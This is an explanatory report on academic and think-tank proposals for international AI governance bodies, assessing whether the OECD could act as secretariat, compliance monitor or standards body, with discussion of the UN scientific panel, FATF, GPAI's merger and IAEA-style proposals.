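# Scholarly Proposals for International AI Institutions and the Place of the OECD

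## What the OECD does on AI, and the three roles in question

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on common rules, shared evidence and joint oversight for artificial intelligence. Since 2023, academics and think tanks have published many designs for international institutions to do this work. An "international institution" is any lasting arrangement among states for joint work, from a treaty organisation with its own staff to an informal group such as the G7. Some authors want a new body, while others would give more work to existing ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an obvious candidate because it held its first forum on AI in 2016, and in 2019 its members adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. How much more it could take on depends on its membership, its powers, and whether the job is to run meetings,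 check compliance or write standards.

### The organisation and its members

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It began work in 1961 and mostly produces economic data, policy analysis and recommendations to governments. According to its *Members and partners* page, the OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It started with 20 and is holding accession talks with eight other countries. Romania, one of the eight, was still a candidate in November 2026, according to ACTMedia's *PM Niculescu* (2026).

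China is not a member of the OECD. It is one of five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners join policy discussions and take part in OECD surveys, but they have no seat on the governing Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit.

The Council works by consensus, so a single member's objection is normally enough to stop a measure. Opening accession talks also requires consensus, according to Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD*. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council can adopt "decisions", which bind members, and "recommendations", which do not. All the AI norms discussed below rest on a recommendation. A government that ignores it may be questioned by its peers but faces no court or penalty. Candidates for membership face closer scrutiny, since OECD committees review whether they are willing and able to implement the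 organisation's legal instruments before the Council admits them.

Political scientists call a body of this kind a club, meaning an institution with limited, mostly like-minded membership. Other bodies are open to all states, such as the United Nations General Assembly with its 193 members. A club can usually agree faster and in more detail because its members start from similar laws and aims, but it cannot speak for non-members. This is a serious limitation in AI because the OECD includes the United States but not China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), produced by a panel that the UN appointed that year.

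Poorer countries have a different complaint, about their lack of influence. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, argues that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most governance frameworks, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. The OECD's partnerships and regional programmes reduce this imbalance, but partners still join discussions whose terms the members have set.

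### Secretariat, monitor and standards body

A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records, drafts papers and follows up decisions for a group of states. The states make the decisions, but the secretariat has some influence over them because it drafts the papers. The OECD has done this work in AI before. From 2020 it hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024.

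A monitor checks whether states or companies do what they agreed to do. Monitoring varies in strength. In the case of restaurant hygiene, an official can read the restaurant's own report, review the town's hygiene rules, or inspect the kitchen. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is like the first of these, because it relies on AI developers to report voluntarily how they apply a G7 code of conduct from 2023.

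A standards body writes shared norms or technical specifications. A technical standard is precise enough to test a product against. For example, the standard for A4 paper sets its size at 210 by 297 millimetres, so a sheet bought in one country fits a printer made in another. A policy norm sets an aim and leaves the means open, for instance that people should be able to understand and challenge the output of an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) write technical standards for AI, while the OECD writes policy norms.

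The word "standard" can be confusing here. The OECD calls its AI Principles the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, but no engineer could certify a product against them. Participants in the discussions behind the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* distinguished technical standards from policy frameworks such as the OECD's, and wanted standards that were primarily technical but written with those frameworks in mind.

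### Principles, definitions and data

The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019. It sets out five values for anyone who builds or uses AI: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

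Non-members can adhere to the Principles, and a number have done so. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, also endorsed AI principles that the OECD describes as drawn from its own. China, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, has therefore endorsed language that began in the OECD. This is some evidence that OECD norms can spread beyond its members, at least while they stay general and require little of those who accept them.

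RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, notes that the Council updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and made further revisions in 2024 to respond to newer concerns. The 2024 revisions added material on misinformation and disinformation, refined the transparency provisions and strengthened the security requirements.

The definition of an AI system may be the most consequential part of the text. In outline, it describes a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after release. RTR points out that the European Union's AI Act uses largely the same definition. A definition in a statute determines which products the statute covers, so the OECD's wording has acquired legal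 force through the EU's legislators.

The OECD does its data work on AI through the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website it launched in February 2020. The site's core is a database of national AI policies, which held over 1,000 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in March 2024 and over 2,200 from more than 88 jurisdictions and organisations by 2026. Governments supply and vet much of the content through national contact points, whom the OECD surveyed every six months as of 2024. The database is therefore good at showing which policies exist, but self-reported entries cannot establish whether a policy works or whether a government carries it out as described.

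The work on incidents has a similar limit. The OECD separates an AI incident, where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, where it could plausibly do so. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) then looks for both in the news. RTR sets out the steps:

- A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
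- Since November 2024, large language models have classified events as incidents or hazards.
- The software adds details such as the type and severity of harm, who suffered it and the country concerned.

The OECD accurately describes AIM, in the heading of its *AIM* page, as an "automated media discourse monitor". It tracks news coverage and does not check compliance. A failure that no journalist hears about will not appear in it, and a rise in the count may reflect a rise in press interest. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework for incidents, so that countries setting up their own reporting systems can collect comparable information. The framework could matter more for oversight than AIM does if regulators adopt it and require companies to report.

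### What the OECD has told the United Nations

The OECD has twice told the UN where it thinks it fits in international AI governance. It first did so in response to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General. The report listed fifteen functions that international governance might need, and the UN asked the OECD, among others, for comments. The OECD's working party on AI governance, where national delegates sit, discussed the reply at two meetings before the deadline of 31 March 2024.

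The OECD (2024) described its "primary function" as "a forum for expert analysis and sharing of best practice", working with business and complementing the UN's work. It credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity building, in AI for social benefit and in human rights law. The OECD's answers on each function are consistent with this modest description.

The OECD is most confident about research roles. For a regular review of the world's AI policies, it offered to extend its database to the UN members still missing from it, possibly under joint branding. It also suggested that a UN official join its expert group on AI futures to help look ahead for cross-border risks. It put forward its AI Principles for aligning norms, but wrote that existing standards organisations should keep their key role in an industry-led system for technical standards.

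The OECD's answers are less substantial for the harder functions. Under enforcement, it pointed to AIM and to the national contact points for its guidelines on multinational companies. These offices, established in 50 countries, help to resolve complaints about business conduct without a court, and the OECD thought they could learn to handle AI cases. Under monitoring and verification, it described a process for judging whether certification schemes match its guidance on due diligence, the checks a company makes for harm in its own operations and supply chain. This process assesses the schemes' rules and does not examine AI models. The OECD proposed some joint action with the UN for most of the fifteen functions, but none for verification. It evidently saw the gap, because it also remarked that the advisory body's diagram of AI governance seemed to lack evaluation, verification and validation.

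The OECD's second submission went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. The text is dated 30 April 2026 (OECD, 2026), and the OECD posted it on 29 June, a week before the forum opened (OECD, 2026, landing page). It has lower standing than the first submission because it came from the AI division of the OECD's staff, and the landing page carries a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily the official views of the organisation or its members.

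The OECD (2026) urged the Dialogue to avoid duplication by drawing on existing references, above all the OECD's own definition of an AI system, incident reporting framework and data. The argument is that when countries define and classify AI differently, developers pay more to comply, products cross borders less easily and efforts to reduce risk work less well. On this view, the Dialogue's value lies in bringing existing work to "a wider global audience". This can be read as a sensible way to save effort, but it is also the position one would expect from an organisation whose definitions everyone would then use. It also treats countries outside the OECD as an audience, although the OECD did stress that taking part should mean more than attendance. The OECD also asked that organisations outside the UN system have a place in the Dialogue. It did not offer in either submission to act as secretariat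 to a UN body.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created both UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It assesses evidence and describes its aim as being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It has no power to regulate or enforce, and the resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters.

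The Assembly appointed the panel's members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate supported capacity building as a core issue for the panel.

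OECD members were on both sides of the dispute over the panel. The European Union spoke in favour of it on behalf of a group that included Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, and the two countries that steered the resolution through, Spain and Costa Rica, are also OECD members. The most important dissenter was the United States. It lost the vote at the UN and the panel went ahead, but the same objection could have stopped the project at the OECD, which decides by consensus.

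The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Its main warning is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel also found dozens of governance instruments in use, little measurement of whether they work, and only "embryonic" institutions for independent assessment of AI capabilities and risks.

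OECD material appears in the report as evidence. The list of more than 380 references includes the OECD's new index of national AI development (AIM), a paper on competition in AI infrastructure and a study of which firms adopt AI. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. This closely follows the OECD definition, though the panel cites no source at that point. So far, the division of labour has been roughly what the OECD asked for. That may change, because the panel has made its own inventory of governance instruments and plans a brief on how well they work, which would move it into an area that the OECD observatory has covered largely alone.

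The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries, over four times the OECD's membership. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no new rules or duties. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw convergence on four points: AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

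Under the last point, the co-chairs called for more coherence among existing initiatives, much as the OECD had. But they assigned convening to the UN because of its "universal membership", which the OECD cannot match. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

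## Two surveys of possible institutions: Ho et al. and Maas and Villalobos

The UN's panel assesses evidence and its Dialogue brings governments together. Two surveys from 2023 cover a much wider range of jobs that international AI governance might involve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the jobs and asked what sort of institution could do them. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, started from existing proposals and sorted them by type. Neither survey argues for or against a larger role for the OECD. Both mention it only briefly, so most of what follows about the OECD is inferred from how they classify it and how they assess similar bodies.

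### Eight functions and who performs them

Ho and ten colleagues listed eight functions that might need international institutions for "advanced AI", meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that a strong international body would have to oversee. Four of the functions concern research and the spread of technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems), and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping countries to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips.

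In a table, Ho and colleagues listed the existing efforts that served each function. The OECD appears once, under building consensus, alongside GPAI, the G7 and the ITU. The text explains that Ho and colleagues regarded the OECD's AI Principles and its Policy Observatory as early efforts at consensus. ISO/IEC appears under setting standards, and export controls on semiconductors appear under controlling inputs. They listed no existing body under supporting implementation or monitoring compliance.

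The same table matches functions to aims. Ho and colleagues thought that building consensus would help spread the technology and make its development safer, but they did not list it as a way to manage geopolitical risk, the danger that states neglect safety because they are competing. For that aim they gave a definite "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. In their scheme, the OECD was active in building consensus but in neither of these two functions.

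The OECD's place in the table is debatable. Ho and colleagues define standard-setting broadly enough to include guidelines on how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it, which arguably covers the OECD AI Principles. The paper does not explain why it lists the Principles under consensus instead, but the choice is consistent with the difference between a policy norm and a technical standard. The table also dates from July 2023, before the OECD began running the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is at least a weak form of monitoring.

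An empty column shows that nobody was doing a job, but not who should do it. Ho and colleagues say their models describe roles for "existing or new institutions", and they do not settle whether bodies such as the OECD should expand to fill those roles.

### Four models

Ho and colleagues grouped the functions into four model institutions. The **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

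A shortage of research is one of the main difficulties. For the IPCC's latest assessment at the time, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, and the literature on the risks of advanced AI was far smaller. Politics is another. Experts nominated by governments, as the IPCC's are, need some protection from their governments' interests, and they have less of it when the science is young. Wide representation makes a report more legitimate but can make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but they suspected that smaller and less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

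The UN has since created a scientific panel that is close to this Commission. The panel follows the IPCC's principle of being relevant to policy without prescribing it, as Ho and colleagues recommended. This probably leaves the OECD little room to host a rival, but the OECD can keep supplying evidence, as it did for the panel's preliminary report.

The **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international standards for the most capable systems, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It would therefore combine two of the roles being considered for the OECD, standards body and monitor. Ho and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

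Such an organisation would struggle to keep pace with AI, because international standard-setting is slow and a frontier model can be outdated within a year. It would also have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to need international rules, when billions of people already use AI every day. Above all, states would need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to advanced AI or computing power. States could also restrict AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified, much as they refuse flights from places without ICAO certification.

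The discussion of membership in Ho et al. matters most for the OECD, though it does not name the organisation. Ho et al. thought that small groups of frontier or like-minded states might have to deal with urgent risks first. But a small group can find it harder to enlist other countries later, and the rules may need to cover every country whose companies are at the frontier. The OECD could serve as the small group, but with its present membership it could not bind China, so it would face the problem of enlisting others from the start.

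The other two models need computing power and engineers more than a forum for governments, so the OECD has less to offer them. The **Frontier AI Collaborative** would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. Its main precedent is Gavi, a public-private partnership that funds vaccination in poorer countries. However, a system powerful enough to be useful may also be dangerous if misused, and access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure or trained people to use it. The **AI Safety Project** would gather leading researchers to work on technical safety, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would depend on companies giving outsiders access to their most valuable models, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

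### How closely a monitor can look

Ho and colleagues order monitoring options by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF goes further by reviewing each country's rules and how well it applies them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues compare this in part to the IAEA's checks on nuclear material.

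Suppose a state promises to make its developers follow a training-safety standard. Under the standard, a company training a very large model must test it for dangerous capabilities at set points and stop training if it fails. One company falls behind a competitor and skips the tests.

With self-reporting, the state files a statement that it has passed the necessary law and that its companies comply. Readers learn what the state and its companies are willing to put on record. This has some value, since a vague answer prompts questions and a false one may cause embarrassment later. But a company that skipped the tests is unlikely to say so, and its report may look just like an honest one.

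In a review of national rules, experts from other countries read the law and question the regulator. They might find that the law carries no penalties, or that the regulator has four inspectors and has never asked a company for its test results. A review can therefore reveal that a government is not enforcing what it promised. It would probably miss the skipped tests unless the regulator had already found them, because the reviewers assess the regulator, not the models.

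Site inspectors could compare the data centre's records of chip use with the company's list of training runs, then ask for the test results from each run. They would have a good chance of finding the skipped tests, and perhaps a run that the company never declared. But inspections would also risk exposing trade secrets and possibly military ones, which would give the state strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might check large runs without exposing secrets, and that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. They warn, however, that talks on verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

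States generally find it harder to agree on monitoring as it becomes more intrusive. This is a particular problem for the OECD because it decides by consensus. Self-reporting is the easiest form of monitoring to agree on there, but it reveals the least.

### FATF and the OECD

FATF's method falls between self-reporting and inspection. Its secretariat is at the OECD's headquarters in Paris but "remains independent from the OECD", according to FATF's brochure *25 years and beyond*. An OECD vacancy notice carried by AML Intelligence also calls FATF an independent body "whose Secretariat is provided by the OECD".

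FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) commits member countries to applying its standards and undergoing peer reviews, which FATF publishes. Reviewers assess whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws work. The Plenary, which includes all members, adopts the standards and decides by consensus. The president, whom the Plenary chooses from among its members, oversees the secretariat. In October 2025, the Plenary adopted reviews of Belgium and Malaysia. Countries in the new round of reviews will get a timetable for the most important improvements (FATF, 2025).

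FATF's influence extends beyond its members. According to the OECD's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's 38 members at the time oversaw the evaluation of 205 jurisdictions. FATF publicly identifies those with serious weaknesses, which affects their reputation and the foreign investment they receive. Ho and colleagues add that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they believe it serves their interests.

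This is good evidence that the OECD can provide the secretariat for a demanding monitoring system, even one that includes countries outside the OECD, since China and Malaysia are members of FATF. But this is much weaker evidence that the OECD could do the monitoring itself, because FATF's members write the standards and adopt the reviews, and the OECD Council has no say in the results. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery is a closer precedent, because it reviews how countries enforce a convention negotiated at the OECD.

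An AI version would also need some equivalent of FATF's financial pressure. A country may lose investment if its controls on money laundering are weak, but weak controls on AI training might attract investment, at least until other states restricted the country's products.

### Seven models and the question of membership

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function. They also listed 35 existing institutions that people commonly cite as precedents and added 24 that they considered promising but underexplored, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards that countries recognise although nobody enforces them.

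| Model | Common examples | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | A forum that would start with non-binding norms |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, FATF | A body to certify countries' oversight of AI |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | An agency to inspect and audit AI systems |
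| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A "Geotechnology Stability Board" |
| International joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Maas and Villalobos describe the OECD as a club that sets norms. They observe that clubs can often move quickly and that many have begun work on AI. They give the OECD slightly more credit than Ho and colleagues did, because they recognise norm-setting as part of governing AI. They still put it in a different category from FATF and the IAEA, the usual examples for coordination and enforcement.

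The main criticism of such bodies that Maas and Villalobos report is that broad membership makes deep agreement harder. An institution with many different members may take years to agree, and may then agree only on the few things nobody objects to. A small club avoids this but leaves out countries whose cooperation it needs.

Whether to include China is the hardest membership question. Some of the writers they cite argue that a forum without China would produce a fractured and ineffective regime, or that talks could collapse in a dispute over whom to invite. Others prefer a coalition of democracies. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed one to promote democratic norms and offer alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China. The OECD's membership puts it closer to such a coalition, though its AI Principles reached China in general form through the G20.

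Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. If this is right, ISO/IEC has an advantage over the OECD in bringing the two countries together, because governments negotiate the OECD's norms.

### The OECD as a possible host

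In the research agenda that closes the review, Maas and Villalobos list places where states could negotiate or host a new AI organisation. They group the OECD with the G7, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) as clubs where like-minded countries could draft a framework for others to join later. They also list the UN and regional organisations such as the European Union. An informal arrangement could also become more formal over time, as a 1947 trade agreement eventually grew into the World Trade Organization.

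Maas and Villalobos list the OECD as a possible host but do not assess whether it would do better than the UN or the G7. They leave it to later researchers to compare these hosts.

Another limitation of the review is that its count of 49 covers new institutions, and so largely leaves out the proposals most likely to favour the OECD. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to international AI governance, including adapting existing institutions, but they concentrated on creating new ones because these might respond better to the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI. They conceded that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions. They also noted that many proposals for political consensus-building would simply put AI on the agenda of an existing body.

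### An IAEA for AI

Maas and Villalobos found that a significant part of the literature refers to some kind of "IAEA for AI". The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed a counterpart for very advanced AI, with powers to inspect systems, restrict their use and require audits.

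Critics doubt that the IAEA model would work for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but a company can copy a trained AI model and send it elsewhere electronically. Stewart, one of the critics in the review, considers the IAEA's advisory missions a better example. These missions assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. They resemble FATF's reviews more than nuclear inspections, and an AI version would be easier to imagine at the OECD. Other critics think that states would never agree to oversight as intense as nuclear inspections, or that it would come too late. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997, forty years after its founding.

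OpenAI returned to the idea in May 2026, just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He said the body could resemble the IAEA. One way to establish it would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

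A network of institutes would be a modest start towards a body modelled on the IAEA. It could share methods for testing models and write common standards, but inspecting data centres in other countries would require a further agreement. The plan, as Bloomberg reported it, includes no role for the OECD, and a body with China as a member could not be an ordinary OECD committee. The OECD could in principle host such a body's secretariat, as it does for FATF, if Washington and Beijing both agreed.

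Altman made a broader version of the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, after company leaders had discussed a standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. This conditional access is close to the incentive that Ho and colleagues suggested. Altman cited the IAEA, international financial standards and aviation safety as models.

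The American government has not taken up the idea. It has tentatively approached China, including about a possible hotline, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). But President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. A day later, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards.

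## Brookings: the OECD as one hub in a network

Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, that many linked forums should share the work of overseeing advanced AI, rather than the single global body that OpenAI's leaders have called for. They treat the OECD as one of these forums. In their main example, its job is to take an idea from a small group of governments and develop it into something a larger group can adopt.

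### The case against a single body

Kerry and colleagues argue that developers do not fully understand what their general-purpose models can do, and that a model can change after release when other companies train it further. They conclude that governance has to adapt quickly and requires constant contact with companies and researchers. They doubt that any one government or organisation has enough expertise to manage alone.

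Governments also want different things from AI. The United States and China see it as a strategic contest, while many poorer countries mainly want access to it. Who needs to be involved therefore depends on the problem. Limits on military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them. Bringing computing power to Africa takes development banks, aid agencies and companies.

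A single body would have to deal with all these disputes at once. Kerry and colleagues expect that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow it, and that it would become a single point of failure. With several forums, work can continue in one while another is stuck. Some forums will duplicate each other's efforts, but Kerry and colleagues see the overlap as a series of natural experiments, some of which will fail.

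The Brookings proposal compares its network of AI forums to the internet, where data can take another route if a cable breaks and no central authority governs the whole. The comparison is limited because AI forums are not interchangeable in the way cables are. If the G7 cannot agree on inspecting data centres, for example, ISO/IEC cannot make that agreement in its place. Even the internet relies on one organisation, ICANN, to coordinate domain names, because two websites cannot share an address. Some jobs in AI governance may also need a single body in charge.

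Companies would play a large part in the network. Kerry and colleagues disclose that Meta and Microsoft donate to both Brookings and CEPS, Renda's think tank in Brussels, and that Google also donates to CEPS. They say the donations did not influence their findings.

### From the G7 to the OECD and outwards

Kerry and colleagues' main example begins in 2016, when Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers. The G7 passed the project to the OECD, which developed it into the AI Principles of 2019. Forty-four countries adopted them, and the G20 drew on them for its own AI principles.

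Much the same happened in 2023, when Japan, again chairing the G7, launched the Hiroshima process on generative AI. Within months the G7 had a code of conduct for developers. The OECD then worked out how companies would report on it, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group of supporters. The G7 presidency passes to a different country each year, so the G7 needs another organisation to follow up its decisions. The OECD does this well, and its staff already know the subject.

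Both examples involve voluntary texts, and no government had to accept an inspection or a penalty. Like its support for FATF, they show that the OECD can help governments with their work, but not that it could monitor them.

Kerry and colleagues leave technical standards to ISO/IEC, the ITU and the IEEE, an engineers' association. They cite a British database of 254 AI standards, published or in development. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is responsible for the most, with 21 published and eight in development. Its members come from 59 countries, more than belong to the OECD or GPAI. Kerry and colleagues want more governments, companies and civil society groups from poorer countries to take part in this work, but do not suggest moving any of it to the OECD.

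### The rise and troubles of GPAI

The Global Partnership on AI is a useful test of these ideas because it began as an attempt to build a new institution. Wyckoff recounts its history in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). He also co-wrote the network paper, so the two papers should not count as independent support for the same view.

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. Every G7 member except the United States supported it at the Biarritz summit in 2019. The United States agreed to support it in 2020, partly because it wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration disliked the association with climate change, so the panel became a partnership. The United States also wanted the OECD to host the partnership and the OECD AI Principles to be its foundation.

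This episode partly supports the claim that networks are resilient. The American veto at the G7 did not end the project, because negotiations moved to the OECD. Cihon, Maas and Kemp noted this in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), while the talks were still going on. But the United States is also a member of the OECD, and the project went ahead only after it dropped its opposition. Having several forums is less of a safeguard when the same country can block progress in all of them.

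GPAI started in 2020 with 15 members and soon had problems. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead. Research centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, while the OECD provided the secretariat. According to Wyckoff's Brookings commentary, other members felt that the two founders were in control, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute to the substance of the work.

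Funding was also a problem, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's research centre, and countries had joined GPAI expecting to pay little or to contribute in kind. Staff came and went, and the work lost momentum.

Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Its experts thought they would recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should do that, at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little that was useful. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was helping to define AI and develop a way to classify AI systems.

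In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick also note that countries had to endorse the OECD AI Principles to join GPAI, which limited how far it could expand. They thought this was one reason GPAI was unlikely to become the authoritative scientific body its founders had imagined. GPAI still grew from 15 members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and Wyckoff considered this growth its clearest success.

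He concluded that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in total. He gave no breakdown. The sum is small by the standards of international organisations, but GPAI still struggled. He advised the UN to bring existing groups together and to reuse a body with a good record before creating a new one.

The UN created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue anyway. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The Dialogue therefore relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations, which is close to the arrangement that weakened GPAI.

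### What the merger changed

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. According to a GPAI concept note (2024), members then considered either keeping GPAI's structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or merging with the OECD's work on AI. They chose to merge and kept the GPAI name. The new partnership began in July 2024 with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

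Wyckoff predicted that the merger would give members more say, a steadier budget and a clearer mission. The terms in the concept note do address all three:

- **Control:** All members have equal standing and decide by consensus, and the secretariat carries out the programme they approve.
- **Money:** The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat. The proposed fee for countries that do not already contribute to that budget was €20,000 a year, down from €54,000.
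- **Mission:** Experts can propose and carry out projects, but governments must approve anything published as GPAI's own work.

Canada, France and Japan still fund their own expert centres, as under the old arrangement. Members' equal standing is limited because the OECD Council adopts GPAI's budget as part of the OECD's overall budget, and countries outside the OECD have no seat on the Council.

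The new structure is operating, with a ministerial council and a plenary that meets twice a year (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs (GPAI 2026). Singapore is not an OECD member, so its role as co-chair is some evidence that countries outside the OECD can lead. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the same month, according to the OECD, but China has still not joined.

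The number of members and meetings does not show whether GPAI now produces work that governments use, which is where the original partnership fell short.

### One body or many

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them. The one for climate change consists of UN treaties, the IPCC, several funds, development banks and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick expect one to form for AI too, for reasons similar to those of Kerry and colleagues. Different institutions can work on different problems, each can choose suitable members, and governments can make progress without waiting for a treaty.

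Cihon and colleagues asked what the history of trade, environmental and security agreements suggests about centralisation, which they treat as a matter of degree. They found arguments for and against it.

| Consideration | Example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental negotiators avoid measures that might conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | A central body |
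| Cost of taking part | Hundreds of environmental agreements mean more travel, reports and secretariats | A central body |
| Speed | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 from 1986 | A network |
| Ability to adapt | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s | A network |
| Breadth or depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | A network |
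| Choice of forum | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to forums they preferred | Depends on the case |
| Coordination | Separate trade agreements grew into the WTO, but only after decades | Depends on the case |

The history of tariff talks supports Kerry and colleagues' worry about speed, though the later round also covered many more subjects. They say less about the resources needed to take part. A large country can send experts to ten forums, but a small one may have to choose two. A formally open network can therefore favour the governments and companies with the most staff. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI companies had joined the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN forums less priority.

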